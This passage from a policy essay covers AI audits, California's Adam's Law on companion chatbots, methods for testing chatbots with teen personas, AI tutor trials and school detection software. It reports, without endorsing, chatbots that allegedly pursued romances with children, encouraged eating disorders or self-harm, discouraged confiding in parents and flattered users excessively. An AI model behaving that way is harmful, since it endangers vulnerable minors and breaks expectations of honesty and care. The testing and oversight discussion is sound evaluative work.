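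Confidential evidence can also be shared without being published. Transluce's full report will go to a board committee. Illinois requires developers to keep the unredacted version of certain published information for five years, so the original would at least still exist if a redaction later looked suspicious.

### Proposals for accrediting auditors

Illinois sets conditions that auditors must meet. A bipartisan draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would go further by having the federal government license and oversee "independent verification organisations", which large developers would hire for audits. A Virginia law, SB 384, requires state officials to study whether a similar system would work. DLA Piper describes both measures.

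The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, a voluntary standard that sets minimum operating conditions for evaluators. Transluce will use it to document the terms of its work at OpenAI. Such documentation would make audits easier to compare, though the standard can't force a company to offer better terms.

The researcher Ajeya Cotra doubts that the field is ready for formal auditing. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that companies do not yet make standardised safety claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. A financial auditor can compare a company's accounts with accepted rules, but no such rules exist for the claim that severe misalignment is "very unlikely", so two licensed auditors could reasonably disagree about the same evidence.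 Cotra therefore wants companies to publish more of the evidence so that researchers can work out what the standards should be.

This is a strong objection to a certificate that declares a model safe, but it doesn't apply to everything an auditor would do. An auditor can already check whether a company ran the tests it promised, whether its monitor covers all its agents, and whether a survey counted a missing answer as a "no". A licence could begin with requirements that are easy to define, such as financial independence, good security and the right to publish a critical conclusion. Licensing alone would not stop a company from revoking an auditor's access. The law would also have to give the auditor a right to the evidence, and require the developer to replace any auditor it dismissed and explain why.

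## Chatbots used by children and teenagers

Audits of frontier developers mostly concern catastrophes that could affect many people, but a chatbot can also seriously harm a single teenager in a private conversation. From July 2027, California will require companies to assess this risk before they release a companion chatbot that children may use, and large companies will later need an independent audit too.

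In California law, a companion chatbot is an AI system that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over many conversations. *Adam's Law*, by the lawyers Eichen and Leong (2026), says this definition probably covers some general-purpose chatbots, because it depends on what the system can do. Suppose a company offers a chatbot that has a friendly character and remembers earlier conversations, and lets anyone aged 13 or over use it.

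### The harms and the Raine case

Roughly half of teenagers report using companion chatbots, and 11% use them daily, according to *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis for California legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The committee also quotes a letter that 42 state attorneys general sent to AI companies in December 2025. In the letter, parents reported that chatbots with adult personas pursued romances with children and told them to keep the relationship secret. Parents also reported that other chatbots encouraged eating disorders or claimed to be real people who felt abandoned when the child left, and that one told a child to stop taking prescribed psychiatric medication. These reports don't show how common such conversations are.

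Emotional dependence is harder to recognise than a sexual message, because each reply may look kind. The committee cites a study in *Science* in which AI models endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people did. Users trusted the flattering models more and wanted to use them again. A company that measures success by time spent in the app could therefore unintentionally make its chatbot more harmful.

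The best-known case is that of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025. His family's lawsuit alleges that over several months ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from seeking help from his family and gave him advice on methods. These are allegations, not court findings, although some news reports, including *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026), present parts of them as fact. OpenAI denied responsibility in its reply to the lawsuit and said that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times.

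Both accounts could be partly true. A chatbot can recommend a helpline many times and still make a teenager's situation worse in its other messages. Such a chatbot would score well on a test that only checked whether the helpline appeared.

### Testing a chatbot the way a teenager uses it

Testers of the company's chatbot would first open accounts with a registered age such as 14, because the company may apply stricter filters to teenagers. They would use the app itself, since a chat product and the API version of the same model can respond very differently to vulnerable users. Adults would play the teenagers, because it would be unethical to put a child in crisis in front of an untested product.

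OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, so the test conversations have to be long. Single alarming messages would miss this weakness. Some scripts should also run over several days, because the chatbot retains information from earlier conversations. In one script, a girl might start with homework and a quarrel with a friend, return the next day to say that she has stopped eating lunch, and after 80 messages write that nobody would miss her. The testers record when the chatbot first responds to a problem, whether it suggests talking to an adult, and whether it drops the subject when she asks it to.

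Clinicians then score the transcripts against written criteria. Preferably, two clinicians score each transcript without knowing which product produced it. The criteria should distinguish replies that encourage self-harm from replies that miss a hint of it, because the two problems need different fixes. Clinicians will disagree about some replies. For example, "That sounds exhausting, tell me more" may be good listening or a failure to act, depending on what the user wrote before.

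Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, published an assessment of four chatbots in November 2025 with Brainstorm, a mental health laboratory at Stanford Medicine. Testers posed as teenagers with signs of conditions such as anxiety, depression, eating disorders and psychosis, and talked to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. The chatbots often responded well to explicit mentions of suicide in short exchanges. They did much worse in longer conversations, where they missed warning signs spread over many messages and got distracted by other subjects. Common Sense Media concluded that all four were unsafe for teenagers seeking mental health support.

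The contrast between short and long conversations is the most useful result, because it shows developers where to look for failures. The assessment does not establish how often real teenagers encounter these failures, since the testers deliberately chose difficult conversations. The models have since been replaced several times, so the ratings are out of date.

### How terms of service deter outside testers

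An outside researcher who tests a chatbot by posing as a child may break the product's terms of service. These commonly forbid users to give a false age, bypass safeguards or collect outputs automatically, and a tester who poses as a 14-year-old and sends a thousand scripted messages may do all three. The company can close the tester's accounts, which ends the study, or threaten to sue. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) reported that fear of suspension or legal reprisals discourages researchers from testing AI systems and from publishing their findings.

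Companies need some of these rules, because a criminal probing for sexual content can look exactly like a researcher. Longpre and colleagues propose that companies promise not to sue or suspend researchers who act in good faith and follow rules for disclosing flaws. This promise seems a small concession for a product used by children. It wouldn't remove every legal risk, since a company can't give testers permission to create sexual material involving minors.

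### What a thousand clean conversations can prove

Suppose the testers run 1,000 independent conversations and the chatbot never encourages self-harm. At 95% confidence, the upper limit for the true failure rate is the rate *p* at which a clean run of 1,000 would happen only one time in twenty:

(1 − *p*)^1,000 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.003.

A failure rate of 0.3% would mean 3,000 failures in a million conversations. To bring the upper limit on the failure rate down to 1 in 100,000, the company would need about 300,000 test conversations without a failure. If a clinician took 15 minutes per transcript, scoring them would take 75,000 hours, or more than 40 years of full-time work for one person. Companies therefore use other AI models to play the teenager and score the replies, but someone then has to check how many failures the scoring model misses.

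The calculation also assumes that the conversations are independent. If the testers ran 20 scripts 50 times each, and the chatbot responded to each script in almost the same way each time, they would in effect have about 20 tests. The upper limit would then be about 14%.

The result also applies only to conversations like those in the test. If all 1,000 involved a suicidal teenager, the limit is 0.3% of such conversations. If they were ordinary chats, perhaps one touched on suicide, and the company has learned almost nothing about how its chatbot handles a crisis. Testers should therefore concentrate on dangerous cases, and the company has to keep monitoring after release for failures too rare to appear in any affordable test.

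### SB 243 and the vetoed AB 1064

California's first law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires operators (the companies offering the chatbots) to have a protocol against suicide and self-harm content for all users. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the user is talking to an AI, suggest a break every three hours and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*. SB 243 does not require anyone to assess a chatbot before release.

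A second bill, AB 1064, would have gone much further by prohibiting companion chatbots from being offered to minors if they were "foreseeably capable" of certain harmful behaviour, such as encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexual interactions. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, arguing that it could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors using these products.

The sampling limit gives this objection some force. Even 300,000 clean conversations could not show that a chatbot was incapable of a harmful reply, so a cautious company would have shut minors out. Supporters could answer that this was right until companies had safer products. Less than a day after the veto, OpenAI's Sam Altman announced plans to allow erotica on ChatGPT for verified adults, according to *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025), from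 the office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the bill. Plans like this make it more harmful to mistake a child for an adult.

### From a ballot measure to Adam's Law

OpenAI and Common Sense Media then each prepared a ballot measure on children and AI. In January 2026 they merged them into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, which Common Sense Media (2026) described as the most comprehensive effort of its kind in the country. The alliance was surprising because OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed a similar bill that Common Sense Media co-sponsored, as KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* noted. A coalition of child-safety and civil-society groups objected to a company writing its own rules. One group, Children Now, found "numerous loopholes" in the text. The sponsors halted the campaign, and legislators used the measure's framework as a starting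 point for SB 1119.

The Senate gave SB 1119 its final approval on 31 August 2026 by 39 votes to 0, and Newsom signed it on 10 September. Its official name is Adam's Law, after Adam Raine. The chaptered text, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces, phases in the duties:

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Operators must determine users' ages or protect everyone as if they were children |
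| 1 July 2027 | Risk assessment before release, public child safety policy, crisis protocol and protective settings |
| 1 January 2028 | Deadline for testing with children and parents whether they can find and use the safety features |
| 1 January 2029 | First audits, for operators with revenue of at least $500 million |
| 1 January 2032 | Audits for smaller operators |

The text seems to leave a gap in the first half of 2027. It deletes SB 243's special rules for known minors without delay, but their replacements take effect only on 1 July. It is unclear what would stop companies from switching off their break reminders for those six months, though doing so would be unwise.

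### The assessment before release

From July 2027, the company has to assess its chatbot before it offers a new or substantially modified version in California. The assessment covers four kinds of harm to under-18s: foreseeable physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, highly offensive intrusions on privacy, and unlawful discrimination. The company must summarise its test results, describe its methods, cite the public benchmarks it consulted and name any child-safety experts who helped. If it used only public benchmarks, it has to justify that. This rule is sensible because few public benchmarks test conversations as long as 80 messages.

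The company must then take measures that "reasonably mitigate" the risks it found. The law sets no minimum number of conversations and no maximum failure rate, and the company can release the chatbot without anyone's approval. It must publish a general child safety policy but not the assessment.

Other parts of the law are much more specific. For child users, the company must take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from:

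- encouraging self-harm, drug or alcohol use, or disordered eating;
- expressing or simulating romantic interest;
- claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion;
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support;
- discouraging the child from taking breaks or confiding in an adult;
- flattering the child out of proportion to the context.

By default, children get no push notifications, at most one hour per session and two hours a day, and only limited use of the chatbot's memory. Only a parent can change these settings. Testers can turn each of these items into a script and a scoring rule.

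### When the auditor comes in

If a company with $2 billion in revenue launches its chatbot in March 2028, it needs a risk assessment first but no audit until 1 January 2029. If it launches in March 2029, it needs the audit before launch. Later audits follow every two years. An update requires an earlier audit only if the company's own risk assessment finds an increased risk to children. The person who writes that assessment will know that finding no increase avoids the earlier audit.

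Many makers of dedicated companion apps probably earn far less than $500 million a year, so they can operate without an audit until 2032. Their products may be riskier for a lonely teenager than a general chatbot whose maker has a large safety team. A threshold based on the number of child users would have matched the risk better than one based on revenue.

The auditor checks whether the company has adopted and followed policies that comply with the law, and describes how the company tested its safeguards. The law does not require the auditor to talk to the chatbot, so an auditor could confirm that the company ran 1,000 test conversations without running any of its own. The company must send the attorney general a summary within 30 business days and publish a shorter one within 90 days. The attorney general can demand the full report only "for cause", and it stays confidential.

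SB 1119 contains two versions of the audit section. The version that appears stricter bars financial interests between auditor and company and requires the lead auditor to sign under penalty of perjury. It applies only if AB 1405, a separate bill on registering AI auditors, fails to take effect by 1 January 2027. That bill became law on 9 September, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), so the shorter version should apply, and the auditor's independence will depend on AB 1405.

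Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one. If a negligent violation affected 20,000 children, the maximum would be $100 million. Families can sue for actual harm, but only over the crisis protocol, the protective settings and similar safeguards. They can't sue under this law over a skipped risk assessment, although its absence would be useful evidence in an ordinary negligence case.

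### The federal inquiry

No federal law requires a comparable assessment. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry into companion chatbots on 11 September 2025. It ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain, among other things, how they test for harm to children before and after release, how they enforce age limits and how they earn money from engagement. The FTC can use such orders to study an industry without suspecting a violation.

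Companies must answer such an order, so the FTC may learn more about their actual testing than California's attorney general will from audit summaries. But the order does not require companies to run new tests.

Some members of Congress prefer a ban. The GUARD Act, as Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in October 2025, would have barred companies from offering AI companions to minors. Testing with teenage accounts would then be largely unnecessary, except to check whether teenagers could get in, and protecting minors would depend entirely on the age check.

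### The same chatbot in the EU

In the EU, a company could release a companion chatbot for children without the conformity assessment that an exam-marking system needs, because companionship is not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. The chatbot would become high-risk if it marked pupils' work, or if it inferred a child's mood from their voice, because the list includes recognising emotions from biometric data. Inferring mood from typed messages would not make it high-risk.

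Some of the Act's other rules do apply. Article 5 bans AI that uses manipulative techniques, or exploits a person's vulnerability due to age, in a way that distorts behaviour and is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot designed to make a 13-year-old feel guilty for logging off could fall under this ban, but an authority would have to show both the distortion and the likely harm. Article 50 requires the company to make clear to users that they are dealing with an AI. The 2026 ban that followed the Grok scandal also covers sexual images of children.

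A company whose chatbot processes intimate information about minors probably needs a data protection impact assessment. Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of the companion app Replika €5 million in 2025, partly because the app had no effective age check. An impact assessment can address harms other than data leaks, but it starts from how the company processes personal data, so the company may never test how its chatbot answers a girl who has stopped eating.

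Which rules apply also depends on where the company puts the chatbot. Inside Instagram or Snapchat, it would fall under the platform's duty to assess systemic risks to minors under the Digital Services Act. That duty probably wouldn't cover a separate app with private conversations. If the company built the chatbot into a talking teddy bear, the EU's General Product Safety Regulation would require a risk analysis before sale, and the regulation specifically mentions risks to children's mental health from connected products. Lawyers disagree about how far the regulation covers an app on its own.

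From 9 December 2026, EU member states must apply a stricter liability directive that treats software as a product and lets people claim compensation for medically recognised psychological harm from a defective one. This gives companies a financial reason to test their chatbots, but no procedure to follow. In a non-binding resolution in November 2025, the European Parliament called for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions unless parents consent. It would be simpler to add companion chatbots for minors to the high-risk list. Under the present rules, the EU will examine software that grades teenagers' essays more closely than the companion chatbots they use.

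### Do age checks cost too much privacy?

California's law makes age checks almost unavoidable. For apps, companies will mostly rely on a signal from the phone's operating system that places the user in an age bracket. On the web, where there may be no signal, they will need another method. Eichen and Leong report that draft state regulations would allow facial age estimation, identity documents and cryptographic proofs, but would not let users simply state their age.

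Adults have good reason to object to showing identification before they can discuss an illness or a divorce with a chatbot. A cryptographic proof partly addresses this objection, because it can confirm that a user is an adult without revealing anything else. Age signals will also be wrong when teenagers use a parent's laptop. The law lets a company skip age checks if it gives everyone the children's protections. Few companies will want to limit paying adults to two hours a day, but a small one with little need for long sessions might.

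A company that bars children altogether has far fewer duties under California's Adam's Law. Forlini (2026) reports in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* that Anthropic negotiated its way out of the law because it does not allow users under 18. This is slightly overstated, because such a company must still determine users' ages and publish how it does so. But it does not have to assess how its chatbot might harm teenagers who use it despite the ban.

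### Could the rules cut teenagers off from help?

Some teenagers talk to a chatbot because they can't talk to anyone at home. The Assembly committee's analysis acknowledges that users value being able to talk at any time without being judged. A teenager who expects the company to alert their parents may stop mentioning suicide, and would then get no help from their parents or the chatbot.

Under the final text, the company may either notify a linked parent or connect the child directly to a crisis line in an imminent crisis. It should not notify the parent if that risks serious harm to the child, and it must tell the child when it notifies a parent. The chatbot may still give age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect and bullying.

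The time limits are a weaker point because the text makes no exception for a teenager who reaches the two-hour limit during a crisis. A careful company would hand the conversation over to a crisis line instead of showing a message that time is up, and its testers should check this case. The ban on encouraging emotional reliance could also lead a nervous company to train its chatbot to change the subject whenever a child is sad. Testers should therefore count cold or evasive replies as failures too, so that a chatbot cannot appear safe by abandoning the child.

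### Did the companies write their own rules?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon took part in the negotiations over SB 1119, according to Forlini. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom*, which relies on reporting by Politico, says that Altman tried to speak with Newsom in the week before the vote and that legislators amended the bill that Friday to narrow families' right to sue. A person familiar with the matter denied that they spoke directly that week. In a letter dated the same Friday, OpenAI (2026) told Newsom that it strongly supported the bill.

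The bill changed a good deal over the summer:

| Subject | Draft of June 2026 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Every year | Before each new or substantially modified version |
| Audit | Every year | Every two years, and before some riskier updates |
| Full audit report | Sent to the attorney general | Available to the attorney general for cause |
| Researchers' access to audit data | Yes, anonymised | No |
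| Punitive damages for families | Yes | No |
| Chatbot's memory | Conversations deleted within 48 hours unless a parent agrees | Off by default, with exceptions, especially from age 16 |

A later draft (CalMatters, 2026) would also have required operators to ensure that a chatbot posed no "unreasonable risk" of the listed harms to minors, but the final law doesn't contain that duty.

Most of these changes suit the companies, and the one on memory matches what OpenAI asked for. In *OpenAI supports California’s bill to advance youth AI safety*, O’Leary (2026), the company's head of global policy, argues that memory helps ChatGPT recognise worrying patterns over time. This is plausible, since a chatbot that keeps no record of earlier conversations can't detect that a girl has skipped lunch all week. But memory also makes a chatbot feel more like a friend, so OpenAI should have to show with tests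 that the benefit outweighs this drawback.

However, one concession came from a civil-liberties group, Oakland Privacy, which had recommended audits every two years. The new timing of the risk assessment is also an improvement, because a yearly assessment could have come eleven months after a dangerous update. Legislators need to hear from companies that know how their products work, and a law that the largest developer supports is less likely to be challenged in court.

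The loss of researchers' access to anonymised audit data is the hardest change to justify. The data would have revealed few trade secrets, and researchers could have used them to check whether 1,000 clean conversations came from 1,000 different scripts or from 20.

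## AI tutors and the harms to students' learning

An AI tutor could pass every safety test for a companion chatbot and still harm students if they finish more homework with its help but learn less from doing it. Tests of the tutor's answers can't show this harm. Many students are exposed to this risk. Fortune (2026) cites a College Board survey of more than 1,000 US high-school students, 84% of whom said they used AI for homework.

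### Better practice scores, worse exam scores

The best-known evidence comes from *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025), a field experiment with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes at a large Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a maths topic, the students worked on practice problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops.

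The classes differed only in the help they got during practice. One group had only their textbook and notes. A second had "GPT Base", a chat window much like ChatGPT that ran on the model GPT-4. A third had "GPT Tutor", which used the same model but had instructions to give hints instead of answers. Teachers also gave GPT Tutor the correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes.

| Help during practice | Average practice score | Average exam score |
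|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. The size of the loss is uncertain (the 95% interval runs from about 3% to 30%), but the loss is unlikely to be due to chance. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores and barely changed exam scores. A school that looked only at practice scores would have concluded that both tools had succeeded.

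Asking the students would not have revealed the harm, because those who used GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those who used GPT Tutor overestimated how well they had done on the exam.

A test of GPT Base's answers would have shown that they were often wrong. When the researchers asked it ten times for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time. But *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the 2024 preprint of the study, concludes that these errors were not the main cause of the lower exam scores. The students' most common message was "What is the answer?", and the researchers think that students used the tool as a "crutch". Even for problems that GPT Base always solved correctly, the estimated effect on exam scores was negative, although that estimate alone could be due to chance.

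Today's models rarely get school maths wrong, so they would do far better on a content test than GPT Base. They are also more useful to a student who only wants to copy the answer.

Students took the exam right after the practice, on very similar problems, so the experiment does not show what they remembered a month later. It also doesn't prove that GPT Tutor was harmless, since the interval for its effect includes a loss of up to 9%.

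### Three larger trials in 2026

Researchers usually report effects on learning in standard deviations, which measure how widely students' scores are spread. A gain of 0.2 standard deviations moves an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. The loss with GPT Base was 0.19 standard deviations.

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial led by Google DeepMind and the organisation Fab AI with 1,763 students in 48 maths classes in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, half the classes spent half of their maths lessons using Guided Learning, a mode of the Gemini chatbot that mostly asks questions instead of giving solutions. Students worked in pairs on a shared device. Their teacher introduced each lesson and led a discussion at the end. An outside company wrote the tests and scored them without knowing who had used Gemini.

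The Gemini classes gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.49. Google equates this with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. The figure in years is large because the conversion implies that students there typically gain only about 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations a year.

The effect also varied widely around this average. Students who were already good at maths gained more. The effect was about +0.35 in grade 8 but slightly negative (−0.08) in grade 7. Only 16 of the classes were in grade 7, so the difference between grades may not hold elsewhere, but a school planning to buy the product for its youngest students would want to know about it.

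*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied students who were behind in maths at 18 Tennessee middle schools over two school years. Randomly chosen grades in each school used the practice website Khan Academy and its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in their daily remedial sessions. Khanmigo gives hints and asks questions but doesn't give answers. Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about as much as other research predicts for Khan Academy without the AI.

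Although the tutor was one click away and 96% of students tried it at least once, the median student wrote to it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of the messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, emphasises a higher figure of 0.14, the estimated effect of taking part actively for a full year. This is a fair estimate for the whole programme, but it doesn't measure the effect of the AI tutor on its own.

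In the third trial, reported in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly gave some of 30 instructors at the University of Maryland an AI study assistant for their courses in autumn 2025. The courses had 2,379 students. In comparisons between sections of the same course, access to the assistant lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and participation in online course activities by 0.90. Across all courses, the grade loss was 0.29 standard deviations, which was not significant at the 5% level. The estimated loss was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their family to attend university.

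### Why the results differ

The Maryland result is the hardest to explain, because only about 15% of the students with access ever used the assistant. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, argues that so little use could hardly have caused such large effects. If the whole loss came from the users, each would have lost about

0.37 / 0.15 ≈ 2.5

standard deviations, enough to take an average student to the bottom 1%. Perhaps the university's endorsement of one AI tool encouraged students to rely on others, such as ChatGPT. But there were only 15 instructors in each group, and final grades depend on how an instructor teaches and marks. In school data from four US states, Mulolli and colleagues found that test scores usually vary more between teachers in the same school than between schools. A few strict markers in the group with the assistant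 could have produced part of the gap.

The trial is also weak evidence about tutoring. Instructors could switch the assistant to a mode that guides students towards the answer, but only two had that mode on at the end of the term. The others left the assistant in its default mode, which answers directly.

The amount of structure probably explains much of the difference between Sierra Leone and Tennessee. In Sierra Leone, teachers built the lesson around Gemini, and 69% of students used it for at least the planned 12 hours. In Tennessee, it was up to students to ask for help. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the tutor was ready for a keen student, but that most students did not use it that way. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026), which reports another experiment on maths practice, found the most encouraging results when the AI was part of an exercise routine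 that students had to master, though the gains were only marginally significant.

The trials also compared the tools with different alternatives. Most of the Tennessee schools already used other maths software in their ordinary remedial sessions, so the AI had to improve on that. In Sierra Leone, where qualified teachers are scarce, the comparison classes got neither Gemini nor the new lesson format, so part of the gain may come from the format.

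Other experiments contradict a rule that schools should only use tutors that withhold answers. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, gave university students an AI tutor before an exam and found a gain of 0.23 standard deviations. Students with unrestricted access did better than those who had to read on their own first. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that off-the-shelf AI raised scores on an unaided test by 0.27 standard deviations, and that the gain remained a week later. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) found that AI tools instructors had designed for their own courses raised scores by 0.32 standard deviations, mostly on proctored written exams.

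These students were older than the Turkish ones and may have had more reason to want to understand the material. Whatever the explanation, nobody can reliably predict from a tutor's features whether it will help a particular group of students, so someone has to test the students.

### How large a trial would have to be

A company with a new algebra tutor could randomly divide students into two groups, give one group the tutor, and later test both groups without it. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, about the size of the loss in Turkey, it would need

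2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² ≈ 392

students in each group. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 provides the 80% chance of detection.

In schools, though, researchers usually have to assign whole classes. Students in the same class share a teacher, so their results tend to be similar and each additional student adds less information. The intraclass correlation measures this similarity as the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes. Hedges and Hedberg, in *Intraclass Correlation Values for Planning Group Randomized Trials in Education*, compiled such values to help researchers plan trials. With classes of 25 and a correlation of 0.15, each group needs

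392 × (1 + 24 × 0.15) ≈ 1,800

students, or 73 classes. The whole trial would take 146 classes and about 3,650 students.

If students took a test at the start of the term, and their scores explained half of the variation both within and between classes, about 37 classes per group would be enough. The trial in Sierra Leone had 24 per group. Judging by its reported margin of error, it had only about a 40% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.2. A significant estimate from a trial of that size is likely to be too high, so the effect in schools elsewhere is probably smaller than the trial's estimate of 0.26.

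A large school district could provide 146 classes for a trial, but a start-up with ten customers could not. Small companies would need to share a trial or find a public body to pay for one.

### Testing a product that changes every month

A trial that lasts a school term will often test a model that is out of date by the time the results are published. Google replaced the Gemini model in the Sierra Leone trial after six weeks. The Maryland assistant ran on GPT-4o, which was several generations behind OpenAI's newest models when the study came out in October 2026.

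Repeating the full trial for each monthly update is therefore not feasible, and it would make little sense because many updates hardly affect how students use a product. In January 2026, for example, Khan Academy made Khanmigo open automatically during exercises, and Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students wrote to it.

A more realistic plan would be one full trial of the basic design before wide release, followed by smaller checks of updates. For each check, the company could randomly give individual students the old or the new version and compare their results on the same quiz, taken without help. If classmates did not influence one another much, this would take about 800 students instead of 3,650. A company with 100,000 users could do that every term.

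Researchers can also keep a trial running and add new products to it. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigns students preparing for the GRE, a US graduate admissions test, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor. It adds new AI tutors as they become available. It found that AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains. However, it counts differences of up to 0.25 standard deviations as equivalent. The loss in Turkey was smaller than that, so a similar loss could still count as equivalent.

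Staged release would give companies and schools evidence before most students had the product. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that the University of Maryland's provost asked for a study before offering the assistant to all 40,000 students, so the first stage reached only 15 instructors' courses. A school district could stage its release by drawing lots for which schools get a tutor in September and which get it in February. The later schools would serve as the comparison group for the first term.

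Each stage of the rollout has to last long enough for the harm to appear. That takes longer than in Utah's acne pilot, because a tutor that weakens students' algebra may not cause visible trouble until the end-of-term exam. The district should also decide beforehand which result would stop the rollout, since it will be reluctant to cancel a product that teachers have already learned to use.

### False accusations by AI-writing detectors

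Many schools try to protect learning by running students' essays through software that estimates whether an AI wrote them. When the software wrongly flags an essay, the student may have to prove that they wrote it.

Even a low error rate causes many false accusations. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of human-written essays and a student hands in 20 essays a year, the chance of at least one false flag is

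1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18%.

In a school with 1,000 honest students, that means about 200 false flags a year. This assumes errors fall on students at random, and they may not. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays from an English test for non-native speakers. The detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of these essays as AI-written, but made few mistakes on essays by US eighth-graders.

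Some newer AI detectors are much more accurate. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial detectors and an open-source one on a large collection of texts. The best, Pangram, had error rates close to zero, while the open-source detector did far worse. A school therefore can't assume that its own detector is one of the accurate ones, or that it works equally well for students who write in a second language.

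The consequences also depend on how the school handles a flag. Australia's public broadcaster reported in October 2025 that the Australian Catholic University had recorded nearly 6,000 cases of suspected misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them involving AI. The university dismissed around a quarter of all referrals after investigating, and it stopped using its AI detector in March 2025. Some students waited months for a decision. A school would do much less damage with the same software if it treated a flag only as a reason to talk to the student and look at earlier drafts.

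### Errors in monitoring software

US schools also use AI to scan students' documents, emails and chats for signs of violence or self-harm. In Lawrence, Kansas, the monitoring product Gaggle flagged about 1,200 incidents in ten months, according to records obtained by the Associated Press. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them non-issues, and more than 200 were false alarms from homework.

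That could still be an acceptable rate. About 400 alerts were not dismissed, and overlooking a suicidal student is far worse than wasting a counsellor's time on a short story. But a false alarm can do much more harm if it goes to the police. In October 2025, a camera system at a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland, mistook a teenager's bag of crisps for a gun. The school's security staff had reviewed and cancelled the alert, but the principal did not know this and reported it. Police then handcuffed the boy at gunpoint.

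A test of the camera software alone would have counted this as one false positive. An assessor could have found the more serious fault only by running a drill with a false alert and watching what the staff did. Monitoring can also change how students behave. For example, they may stop writing honestly about their problems on school accounts, which a count of false alarms doesn't include.

### When the EU's education category applies

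Under the AI Act, an AI tutor is high-risk if the provider intends it to evaluate learning outcomes, including when the results steer a student's further learning. An algebra tutor that marks each exercise and uses the marks to choose the next lesson would probably qualify. The exemption for limited tasks is unlikely to apply, because the tutor builds up a picture of each student's weaknesses, which is probably profiling. From December 2027, its provider would have to complete the same high-risk procedure as the exam-marking company.

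A tutor that only explains and answers questions is outside the category. Neither tool in the Turkish experiment graded students or decided what they studied next, so both would have been outside it too. The EU would therefore require the full procedure for a program that sets suitable exercises, but not for the chat tool that lowered exam scores in the experiment.

The category also has gaps for the other two kinds of software. It covers systems that detect prohibited behaviour during tests, which clearly includes exam surveillance. It may not cover detectors for essays written at home, unless the result feeds into the grade. The education list does not include scanning students' chats for signs of self-harm.

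Even for a high-risk tutor, the Act does not explicitly require evidence that students learn. The provider must test the system's accuracy, which for the algebra tutor means whether it marks exercises correctly. The provider must also assess risks to fundamental rights, which the Act's recitals say include the right to education. A regulator could argue that a tutor that leaves students worse at algebra puts this right at risk, but a provider could easily read the law differently. A harmonised standard that called for testing students later without help would resolve this ambiguity for educational products.

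### What US schools rely on

No US federal law requires anyone to assess an AI tutor before a school buys it. In July 2025 the Department of Education issued guidance confirming that schools may spend federal grants on AI, including AI tutoring, if they follow each grant's existing rules. The guidance also sets out principles, such as keeping teachers in charge and protecting students' data, but it does not require a trial.

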